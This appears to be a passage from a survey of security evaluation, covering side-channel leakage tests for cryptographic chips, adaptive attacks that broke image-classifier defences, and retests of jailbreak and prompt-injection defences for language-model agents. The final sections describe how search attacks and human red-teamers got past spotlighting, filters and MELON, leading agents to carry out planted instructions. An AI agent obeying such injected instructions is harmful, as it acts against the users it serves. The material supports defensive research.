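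The table shows the formula's results for leaks of several sizes. The last two columns give the chance that a single run with the 5 percent false-alarm rate detects a leak at one point.

| Size of leak (*d*) | Traces for 80% power | Detected with 10,000 traces | Detected with 100,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 785 | almost always | almost always |
| 0.04 | 19,600 | 52% | almost always |
| 0.01 | 314,000 | 7% | 35% |
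| 0.001 | 31 million | 2.8% | 3.6% |

The bottom row is barely better than chance, since a point with no leak crosses the threshold in a given direction 2.5 percent of the time. With the original threshold of 4.5, the test would need about 1.1 million traces for *d* = 0.01 instead of 314,000.

Whether this matters depends on how small a leak attackers can use. Whitnall and Oswald attacked AES on an ARM processor, an older microcontroller and an RFID chip, and kept only the points in the trace where a simple attack reliably found the right key. The weakest leak at these points had a *d* of about 0.04 on the ARM processor and the microcontroller, and 0.06 on the RFID chip. These were easy targets, and the recordings they plotted contained no more than 10,000 traces each. A level 3 test of the same size would have had about an even chance of detecting a leak of 0.04 at a given point in one run,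 and only a 9 percent chance if the tester split the traces between two runs and required both to agree.

A device usually leaks at more than one point, though, and the tester needs to find only one leak. In an example based on the ARM recordings, with 30 leaks of this size, a level 3 test with the repeat run would find at least one 93 percent of the time, and a level 4 test would almost always find one. So the level 4 sample was adequate for leaks of this size, provided there were enough of them.

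It was far too small for good hardware protections. Whitnall and Oswald cite successful attacks on masked circuits that used up to 500 million traces, and they argue that evaluators should care about leaks as small as *d* = 0.001. If a protected program leaks that weakly at just one of the 100,000 points in a trace, a test with the Bonferroni correction needs about 180 million traces to detect the leak reliably.

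These figures are also evidence against treating a leakage test as a more efficient substitute for an attack. An attacker looks for one particular weakness with a tool suited to it and can use what is known about how the device leaks, whereas a general test has to allow for a leak anywhere. Whitnall and Oswald therefore expect attacks to need fewer traces than leakage tests, and they warn against reading the number of traces in a test as a measure of resistance. They suspect that the 2016 edition's numbers were so low because they came from an older US standard based on attacks.

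### What the test leaves out

Collecting more traces will not reveal a leak that the test does not cover. Whitnall and Oswald borrow the idea of coverage from software testing, where it means the share of a program's code that the tests run. For a side-channel test, they ask which values inside the cipher the tester has examined, at which moments, on which side channels, and for how many keys and inputs.

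By this measure, the 2016 edition covered little. Its tests for ciphers such as AES compared only the average of the traces at each moment separately, using a single key and, for the fixed group, a single input. Masking is designed to make these averages independent of the data, so a chip can pass such a test and still be broken by a second-order attack, as with the masked Kyber software. An evaluator can transform the traces so that a similar test finds second-order leaks, but the 2016 edition did not require this.

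The second edition of ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* appeared in January 2024. ISO/IEC state in the foreword that they updated the tests in line with research, so Whitnall and Oswald's error rates should not be applied to this edition. Its scope is still first-order attacks, and it does not require tests of higher-order ones.

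The new edition's introduction is unusually frank about the limits of the tests. It says that they are closed-box, meaning that the tester works only from the outside, and that they take no account of countermeasures "such as random masking". They do not cover all possible attacks, and more sophisticated ones may succeed. They look for leaks only while the device is computing with a key, so they would miss a leak that occurs as the key travels between parts of the chip. Even a kind of attack that the device was tested against may succeed if the attacker has better equipment or more time. Because the tests are closed-box, they can provide "low to medium" assurance but not high assurance.

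ISO/IEC also say that beyond a certain number of traces, assurance stops rising significantly. This is compatible with Whitnall and Oswald's call for larger samples, because extra traces reveal smaller leaks of the kind the test looks for but don't reveal other kinds. For a well-masked chip, the other kinds probably matter more.

### The tests' current status

Azouaoui and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the US scheme was about to adopt these tests. More than six years later, it has not fully done so. FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790, but NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* page, last updated in November 2025, still lists the 2012 edition of that standard and the 2017 edition of the accompanying test requirements.

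NIST also reserves the right to specify, in a separate publication, which side-channel tests it accepts. A draft revision, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2021), went out for public comment in August 2021, and NIST is still developing it, according to a note from January 2025. Until NIST defines these tests, item 12.A of its guidance to laboratories puts protection against side channels under a general heading for other attacks. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, a log of changes to the guidance up to November 20, 2026, lists no revision of that item since March 2024. A FIPS 140-3 certificate alone is therefore not evidence that a laboratory ran the ISO/IEC 17825 tests.

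ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), the third edition of ISO/IEC 19790, was published a year after the new leakage tests, which were written for the second edition. ISO/IEC's *Test requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) keeps a section on non-invasive security, with separate requirements for levels 3 and 4. The testing company atsec, in *Exciting News* (2025), credits the revision to five years of feedback from laboratories, vendors and the US-Canadian programme that issues FIPS certificates. But according to atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025), Carolyn French, the lead editor of ISO/IEC 19790, told a conference that year that parts of the text would need further guidance from that programme before laboratories could apply them.

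### Cheap tests and expensive ones

ISO/IEC (2016) offered the standard only as an efficient first check. It described the approach as "push-button", with tests that are technically sound, repeatable and moderate in cost. Whitnall and Oswald dispute the soundness of the tests in that edition, but the tests do have the other two advantages.

The 2016 edition limited total recording time to 72 hours at level 3 and 288 hours at level 4. A laboratory can automate most of the work and doesn't need a specialist to find the best attack on each new design. Two laboratories that follow the same written procedure should reach similar results, which is hard to guarantee when the outcome depends on how inventive an evaluator is. Anyone can buy the standard and criticise it, as Whitnall and Oswald did, but people outside the industry can't do the same with the Common Criteria list.

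The test also catches gross faults. On the three devices that Whitnall and Oswald attacked, the strongest leaks had a *d* between 0.4 and 1.4. A test with 10,000 traces almost always detects leaks of that size, even at the strict threshold. A manufacturer who forgot to protect part of a cipher, or whose compiler removed the protection, would probably find out. This makes the test worth running on a device that would otherwise get no side-channel test.

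Attack-based testing finds more, but it takes scarce experts a lot of time, and the list of attacks to consider keeps growing. Whitnall and Oswald think this is unsustainable. As a compromise, they propose that the evaluator first explore how a device leaks and then run a smaller number of well-chosen tests with enough traces. They also want every report to state the error rates, the smallest leak the test could have detected, and what the test did not cover. A buyer could then tell whether a pass means "no leak larger than 0.04 in the averages" or "no successful attack by an expert team".

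### Starting from the worst case

In the worst-case evaluation that Azouaoui and colleagues propose, the evaluator starts with the source code or circuit description, chooses the inputs and keys, knows the random numbers used for masking, and can switch off countermeasures where possible. The evaluator can also record as many practice traces as are useful, and then builds the strongest attack possible. If that attack works, the evaluator takes the advantages away one at a time and measures or estimates how much harder the attack becomes. Most evaluators instead start with what an outsider would have and see how far they get.

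A report of this kind would contain several numbers. For ANSSI's program, it could give how much effort an attack would take for a fully informed attacker, for one with the code but not the masks, and for one with neither. A manufacturer could then argue that real thieves will not have the code, and a buyer could decide how much to rely on that argument.

Azouaoui and colleagues also argue that the method can save time, because an evaluator who knows the masks can use simple, well-understood statistical tools. Without the masks, no known method is guaranteed to find the best combination of moments.

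They examine each step of an evaluation to find where a tester might still overestimate a device's security. Nobody can prove that a measurement setup is the best possible, and a poor one adds noise that makes masking look stronger than it is. They suggest comparing equipment on standard boards and sharing good practice. Given an accurate statistical model of the leakage, the steps of extracting the information and combining it into a key are fairly well understood, at least for simple attacks. More advanced attacks that solve for the whole key at once are harder to tune, so they recommend that evaluators try both kinds and treat a large gap between the results as a warning.

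Building the statistical model is the riskiest step. The evaluator can try the likely combinations of moments when there are two shares, but many shares produce too many combinations to try, even for someone who knows the design and every random number. The evaluator may then have to add a safety margin. An evaluator who starts from the worst case can therefore still miss the worst attack.

Masure describes another way to deal with attacks that nobody has found. An evaluator measures how noisy the device is and uses a proof, like the one Chari and colleagues gave for masking in 1999, to calculate a lower bound on the number of traces any attack would need. But this bound may be far below what any real attack needs, and a manufacturer would then have to add protection, which slows the chip, to meet a target that the old design may already have met.

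## Image-classifier defences that failed when attackers adapted

Machine-learning researchers saw image-classifier defences fail against adapted attacks before chatbots were in wide use. Between 2017 and 2020, three teams retested 32 published defences, all but one for images, and at least partly defeated 30. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, belonged to all three teams. The two defences that held were both versions of adversarial training.

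### Small changes that fool a classifier

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "truck" or "aeroplane". An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small neural network that read 98.63 percent of handwritten test digits correctly. It recognised one 7 with almost complete confidence, but misread an altered copy as a 1 with 71 percent confidence. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 30 percent of the range from black to white, accuracy fell to 0.41 percent.

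Much smaller changes can fool a classifier of photographs. Researchers often use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The altered photograph looks the same to a person as the original.

Most attacks use the gradient of the network's loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower it. The attack changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats. This requires access to the network itself, and most designers in this field assume the attacker has it, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle.

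Hummel and colleagues also tried a simple defence that rounds each pixel to one of 16 shades of grey. With changes of up to 15 percent, it raised accuracy under attack from 32 to 47 percent. But they had made the altered images by attacking the unprotected network, so the attack set was fixed. They did not present the gain as strong protection.

### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers that proposed detecting and rejecting altered images. They first considered an attacker who didn't know a detector was present but used a stronger general attack than some of the original papers had. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than people had believed. One had caught 99 percent of the images made by simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train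 caught 81 percent and also rejected 28 percent of unaltered images.

They then designed an attack for each detector and evaded all ten. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and the other two helped only on simple images.

One detector relied on a statistical difference between real and altered images of digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the images, which are almost always black in that dataset. The attacks used to test the detector happened to brighten the edges slightly, so it was detecting a side effect that an attacker could avoid by leaving the edges unchanged. The difference did not appear in photographs.

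But knowing the defence didn't guarantee a good attack. Another detector switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer changed. It still caught 60 percent of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly good defence. They found that the measure of success their attack optimised was badly scaled, replaced it, and succeeded 98 percent of the time. They considered this the only detector they had not completely broken, because on photographs it forced an attacker to make changes about five times as large, though people still could not see them.

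Keeping a detector secret helped little in the cases tested. An attacker who knew how one detector was trained, but had no access to it, could train a similar one on other data and attack that. The resulting images fooled the original detector 98 percent of the time.

### Obfuscated gradients

Designers began to test new defences with strong gradient attacks, and many passed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that slight changes to an image could still fool the classifier, but following its gradient no longer led an attack to those changes. They got past six of the seven completely and the other partly.

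A defence can make the gradient useless in several ways. If it rounds the pixels first, a tiny change to the image usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. If it resizes the image at random, the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. If it passes the image through a long chain of computations, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. Athalye and colleagues replaced rounding with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient, averaged gradients over many runs of a randomised defence, and reformulated the problem to avoid the long chain.

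One defence resized images at random. The strongest attack its designers tried left the classifier with 32.8 percent accuracy. They dismissed an attack that averaged over many more of the random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging later reduced the accuracy to zero.

Another defence, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had kept 80 percent accuracy under attack. The retest cut this to 30 percent, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. An attacker with more information should not do worse, so there was already a warning in the designers' own results, where a direct attack with full access left accuracy at 80 percent but images made by attacking a different model cut it to 67 percent.

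Athalye and colleagues list other such signs. For example, an attack that may change an image without limit should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is at fault. Most of the simpler attacks that Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald tried on masked chips failed a similar check, because they could not break an unmasked circuit either.

Obfuscated gradients also resemble masking that passes a first-order leakage test but fails against a second-order attack. The image researchers don't make this comparison, and it is imperfect because masking gives real protection on a noisy chip, whereas most of the seven image defences gave little or none once the attacker had a usable gradient.

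### Thirteen defences with better tests

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether these tests were good enough. They chose 13 defences from three leading conferences, 12 for images and one for speech recognition, and got past every one, even though all but three of the papers included an explicit adaptive test.

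The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for six of the defences. The attacker could change each colour value by about 8, or by 2.5 for the varied ensemble.

| Defence | Original test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes across several networks | 57% | under 5% |
| An ensemble of networks trained to differ | 48% | 0% |
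| Blending the input with other images | about 57% | 44% |
| Deleting and reconstructing pixels, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Adversarially trained detectors used as a classifier | 55% | 37% |

The 44 percent for blending is close to the 42.5 percent that the same network scored without the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to cover different ideas and reported every result, so they did not select defences for having failed. This makes their count better evidence of how often such tests go wrong than a collection of separately published breaks, though the 13 aren't a random sample. The designers of 12 of the defences confirmed the findings.

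Some of the original tests used a suitable attack but didn't run it properly. The tests of the varied ensemble stopped their main attacks after ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48 to 26 percent, and running 250 steps cut it to 10 percent. Making three attempts per image brought it to 7 percent, and repeating a different kind of attack a few times brought it to zero. Much of the ensemble's apparent security came from stopping the attacks early, just as a chip can look secure when it is tested with too few traces.

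Other designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, but hadn't adapted it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers of the adversarially trained detectors had done everything right, and expected that defence to hold. But the designers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors at once, when fooling one was enough, so it wasted part of the change it was allowed to make to the image. Targeting one wrong class at a time worked better.

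The retests needed no new techniques, and the successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They therefore treat resistance to earlier attacks, including adaptive attacks on other defences, as only a sanity check. Nasr and colleagues later found the same weakness in tests of language-model defences.

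### Adversarial training and certified defences

The method that held up was described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and four colleagues. Ordinary training chooses the network's weights, *w*, to make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training instead solves

min over *w* of the average of [ max over allowed changes *c* of loss(*x* + *c*, *y*; *w*) ]

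where *x* is an image and *y* its correct class. At each step, the program attacks the current network to find a harmful change to each image, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly. The attacks keep up with the network as it learns, which a stored collection of altered images cannot do.

Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for this method and measured 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, at the usual limit on changes to the image. The other surviving defence was a variant with weaker claims. Both results hold only for the kind of change used in training. A network trained against small changes to every pixel has limited resistance to changes measured in other ways.

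The attack used in adversarial training must also be strong. Adversarial training worked better alone than when combined with either thermometer encoding or pixel reconstruction. These defences probably weakened the training attack, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

Certified defences come with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, one such defence, the program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely affects the whole collection of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies gets the winning answer, no change smaller than *σ* × *z* can alter the result. Here *z* is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability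 *p*, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, then with *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *z* is 2.33 and the guarantee covers changes up to 1.16. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives a total of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. So even a 99 percent majority would not certify the image against every change the usual test allows. The program must also estimate *p* from a sample, so in practice the guarantee holds only with high confidence.

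### AutoAttack

Many researchers were running attacks badly, so a standard set that needed no tuning was an obvious remedy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines three attacks that follow gradients with one that only queries the classifier. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models.

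Part of the improvement came from removing a way for models to pass by accident. Multiplying all of a network's internal scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, but its confidence rounds to 100 percent and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found a published model whose gradient had almost vanished in this way, and dividing its scores by a constant made the standard attack work much better. One of AutoAttack's components uses a ratio of score differences, which such multiplication doesn't affect.

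Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues compared its results with their own on four defences that both teams had tested. Tramèr's team had completely broken two that AutoAttack broke only partly. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, deals with this by restricting which defences it accepts. It generally excludes those that use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each image, unless they have concrete proofs. Such features often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The organisers also invite adaptive attacks on listed models, to discourage designers from building defences that resist only AutoAttack. These rules make a fixed set of attacks more informative, but someone still has to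 study and test the excluded defences individually.

AI agents may make that work easier. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents the papers and code for published defences and had them write attacks. The best agent on real research code broke 21 percent of 51 implementations. Another broke 75 percent of 24 versions simplified for teaching, but only 13 percent of the real ones. These scores are from March 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. The researchers had found 211 suitable papers with public code, but could run the defences from only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

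### Image robustness in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024. Under the usual limit on changes to the image, the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28 percent of images correctly when attacked with AutoAttack, up from 47 percent in 2018. The same model classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly, so the attack still makes it misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise gets right. Average accuracy under attack for all 98 models in this category is 53 percent. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection, the average is 47 percent, even though the attacker may change each colour value by only 4.

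Robustness also makes models less accurate on unaltered images. The best defended CIFAR-10 model gets 6.4 percent of them wrong, compared with 0.5 percent for the best undefended model. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design. For the 41 models that Bunzel could compare with an undefended network of the same design, accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower on average. The robustness scores are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them.

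## Language-model defences retested by adaptive attackers

Early papers on jailbreaks measured success in different ways, so their results could not be compared. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in the earlier work. The maximum answer length varied between papers, and this alone could change an attack's success rate by up to 30 percent. Researchers responded with standard test suites, which made results comparable but also made it easy to test a new defence only against older attacks.

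### Three fixed suites

HarmBench is a list of 510 harmful behaviours, such as helping with cybercrime or writing disinformation. Attack methods turn each behaviour into test inputs, and a classifier checks the model's answers. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that produce the harmful behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences, and found no attack or defence that worked well everywhere. Some methods write new inputs for each model, which makes HarmBench less rigid than a list of stored prompts, but the methods themselves do not change to suit the defence.

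In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) collected 100 harmful behaviours and paired each with a harmless request on the same subject, to detect models that refuse everything. They also published jailbreak prompts that had worked on particular models, so that others could rerun them. But they wrote that a proper test of a defence needs attacks tailored to it, and that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate.

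*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a current suite from Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers. The suite has 1,849 prompts written by people, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt is a single message with no follow-up. A language model judges the answers and counts one as a violation if it is geared towards attack and specific enough to act on. In September 2026, the worst of six models was one that anyone can download, and it produced violations on 44 percent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 percent, and the best two stayed under 1 percent.

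All six models faced the same prompts, so the suite shows that some are much easier to misuse than others. It is weaker evidence of how well a model that scored under 1 percent would resist a persistent attacker. Oathout and colleagues advise developers to test models as coding agents too, and to score whole conversations, since attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces.

### What a perfect score rules out

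Suppose a defence blocks all 300 prompts in a fixed suite. If each prompt had a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all 300 would fail is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the tester can be roughly 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of prompts, so blocking 3,000 prompts out of 3,000 would lower it to 0.1 percent.

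This limit applies only to prompts drawn at random from the same pool as the 300, but attackers don't choose prompts at random. If the best attack is outside the pool, testing more prompts from the pool won't find it.

Similar prompts weaken the result further. Suppose the 300 prompts apply 20 tactics to 15 requests each, and the defence either always blocks a tactic or never does. The tester has then run only 20 independent trials. If all 20 tactics fail, up to about 14 percent of the tactics in the pool could still work.

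Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, express the problem of untested attacks as an inequality. *C* is the set of all classes of attack, *S* is the set of classes that the tester tried, and *R*_c is how often the target survives the best attacker who is restricted to class *c*. Then

min over *c* in *S* of *R*_c ≥ min over *c* in *C* of *R*_c

The left side is the measured robustness, and the right side is the target's real robustness. The two are equal only if the tester included the weakest class. For example, a target might withstand 99, 97 and 95 percent of attacks from three tested classes, but only 20 percent from a fourth that nobody tried. The measured robustness would be 95 percent, when the real figure is 20 percent. Testing more prompts from the first three classes would make the 95 percent estimate more precise, but it wouldn't reveal the target's weakness to the fourth.

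The inequality also assumes the best possible attacker in each tested class, but a stored prompt seldom represents one. A fixed suite can therefore overstate robustness even against the kinds of attack it includes. Most suites report an average over all prompts, which again hides the class of attack that the defence handles worst.

### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues measured the size of this gap in practice for 12 defences, in a paper released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For each one, Nasr and colleagues chose the automated attacks they expected to work best from three families: gradient-based, reinforcement learning and search-based. They also used human red-teaming against most of the defences against prompt injection.

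Eight of the defences against prompt injection were tested on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an AI agent handles email, calendars and chat. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's planted instruction at least once. The table lists the three defences for which Nasr and colleagues report both an early rate against fixed attacks and a later one against their search attack.

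| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off part of the text so the model can tell sources apart | about 1% at best | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | about 1% at best | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 2% | 96% |

Two other defences that relied on training did no better. Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, failed on every HarmBench request, and StruQ, a prompt-injection defence, failed in every case tried. Nasr and colleagues conclude from these failures, as researchers had from image classifiers, that training on attacks computed in advance does not protect a model against new ones. RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to block jailbreaks, let through 98 percent of them.

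Four of the 12 defences were filters that inspect text for injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search attack succeeded at least 90 percent of the time against three of them (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71 percent of the time against PIGuard.

The last two defences depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether text stops a model from repeating a secret word, and the attackers got past it in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent takes the same actions again, the untrusted text must have caused them. Using the search attack, the attackers beat MELON 76 percent of the time without knowing its design and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of it. Keeping the design secret therefore provided only a small part of MELON's apparent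 protection.

### Why the fixed attack gave the wrong answer

The figure of about 1 percent depends heavily on the underlying model. Nasr and colleagues measured it for spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against injections. The same fixed attack succeeded 28 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and never on GPT-5 Mini. The next table gives more results for the last two models.

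| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
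| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack failed on GPT-5 Mini even with no defence in place, so a designer who tested on that model could have reported a perfect score for any defence, however weak.

Against the search attack, PromptGuard made no difference on GPT-5 Mini, while spotlighting cut the success rate from 75 to 47 percent. Nasr and colleagues conclude that instruction-based defences add no robustness, which fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro well but is too strong for GPT-5 Mini. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, and note that results vary a good deal between runs of the search.

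They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack had tried, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. This compares the combined results of many people with a single run of a program. If 100 people each had a 5 percent chance on a scenario, at least one would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75 percent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Still, people succeeded on the nine or so scenarios where the search failed, so testing only with automated attacks can miss weaknesses that people find.

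### Adaptation and repetition

A second study of AgentDojo also found a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though a smaller one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences on two small open models and recorded the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose by 11.5 percentage points, and the average increase across the two models was 15.8 points.

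These figures probably exaggerate the effect of adaptation. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive attacks on only 40, and for those they deliberately picked cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable.

Their averages over all attacks provide a rough check on whether the choice of cases explains the adaptive attacks' higher success rates against the defences. On the undefended Qwen model, fixed attacks succeeded 33.3 percent of the time and adaptive attacks on the chosen cases 32.1 percent, so the adaptive attacks were no more successful overall. With PIGuard, which had learned to stop the fixed attacks, the rate rose from 3.3 to 33.8 percent, so PIGuard gave no protection against the adaptive ones. With MELON, the rate rose from 3.9 to 20.8 percent. The choice of cases can hardly explain increases of that size.

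He and colleagues also propose their own defence, RETA, which trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. On Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks succeeded 2.90 percent of the time on average and adaptive attacks 2.92 percent, or seven times in 240 attempts. The most successful adaptive attack worked in three of 40 cases, or 7.5 percent. This is promising, but the designers ran the test themselves, and many image defences passed their designers' adaptive tests before outsiders broke them.

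Training a model on adaptive attacks does not necessarily protect it against other attacks. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on attacks from a program that had come to use only two templates. The model then resisted those attacks better, but its failure rate against an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent.

An attacker who gets more tries will succeed more often even without learning anything, so a higher success rate after many attempts doesn't prove that adaptation helped. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, separated the effect of adaptation from that of extra tries. It used three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier answers,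 while the defender started afresh each time.

In the first round, the attackers' success rate was 0 percent against Claude and GPT and 1 percent against Gemini. By round 15, it had reached 7.9 percent against Claude, 9.5 percent against GPT and 16.8 percent against Gemini, and it was still rising when the test ended. Jain and colleagues then used three of the scenarios to compare attackers who could see their previous attempts and the defender's answers with attackers who could not. Both groups had 15 attempts. Attackers who could see the history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not succeeded in none.

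So repetition without feedback achieved little here, but the samples are small. Jain and colleagues point out that no successes in 36 contests is compatible with a true success rate of up to 9.6 percent. They also found that two of the 13 successes were doubtful, because the defender had approved code after the attacker repaired it.

Their study also helps explain why stored attacks are weak. They saved 62 successful input sequences and replayed them. The sequences worked again in 67 percent of trials against the model that had originally failed, but in only 12 percent against the other two models. A suite of prompts that once defeated an older model may therefore be a weak test of a new one.

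### The attacker's budget and access

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, but their search attack stopped after 800 queries per scenario and usually succeeded much sooner, so it may also be practical for criminals with less. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence, 14 with spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, and 46 with PIGuard. Across all the models and defences, the medians ranged from 13 to 110. The medians exclude scenarios in which the search failed, so they understate the typical effort. Even so, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching hardly slowed the attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

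The competition also recorded the share of individual submissions that succeeded, which gives a different picture of effort. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, MELON reduced that share from 11.1 to 0.4 percent, so people still got through but needed far more tries. On GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the share was 1.9 percent without MELON and 2.4 percent with it. For a company that wants to delay attackers, these rates are more useful than knowing that somebody eventually succeeded.

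The objection about access is stronger. Nasr and colleagues gave the search program that attacked the filters each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service might not reveal. Some of their other attacks used the probabilities that the model assigned to words. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions live, though they did not know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. Someone who plants an instruction in a stranger's email would normally see none of this, and might get only one attempt before the victim notices. The first-round rates of 0 to 1 percent may be closer to what that attacker would achieve.

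The comparison with and without history therefore suggests that withholding feedback could protect against attacks. It would help less if attackers can buy access to the same product, develop an attack on their own account and then use it on the victim once. Attacks replayed against the same model succeeded 67 percent of the time, which suggests that this would often work, although the victim's emails and tasks would differ from those the attacker had practised on.

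### Unreliable graders

Many of these rates depend on a program that classifies answers as harmful or harmless. Chao and colleagues tested six such programs on 300 examples and found that they agreed with the majority view of three experts between 56 and 91 percent of the time. The worst, which only looked for certain phrases, wrongly counted 64 percent of the harmless examples as successful jailbreaks. Another missed 61 percent of the harmful ones.

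Even the best grader wrongly flagged 11.6 percent of the harmless examples. Many of those were chosen to be difficult, but a grader with that error rate in ordinary use could not measure a true attack success rate of 1 percent, because false alarms would outnumber real successes by about 12 to one. A grader that misses harmful answers can make a weak model look safe.

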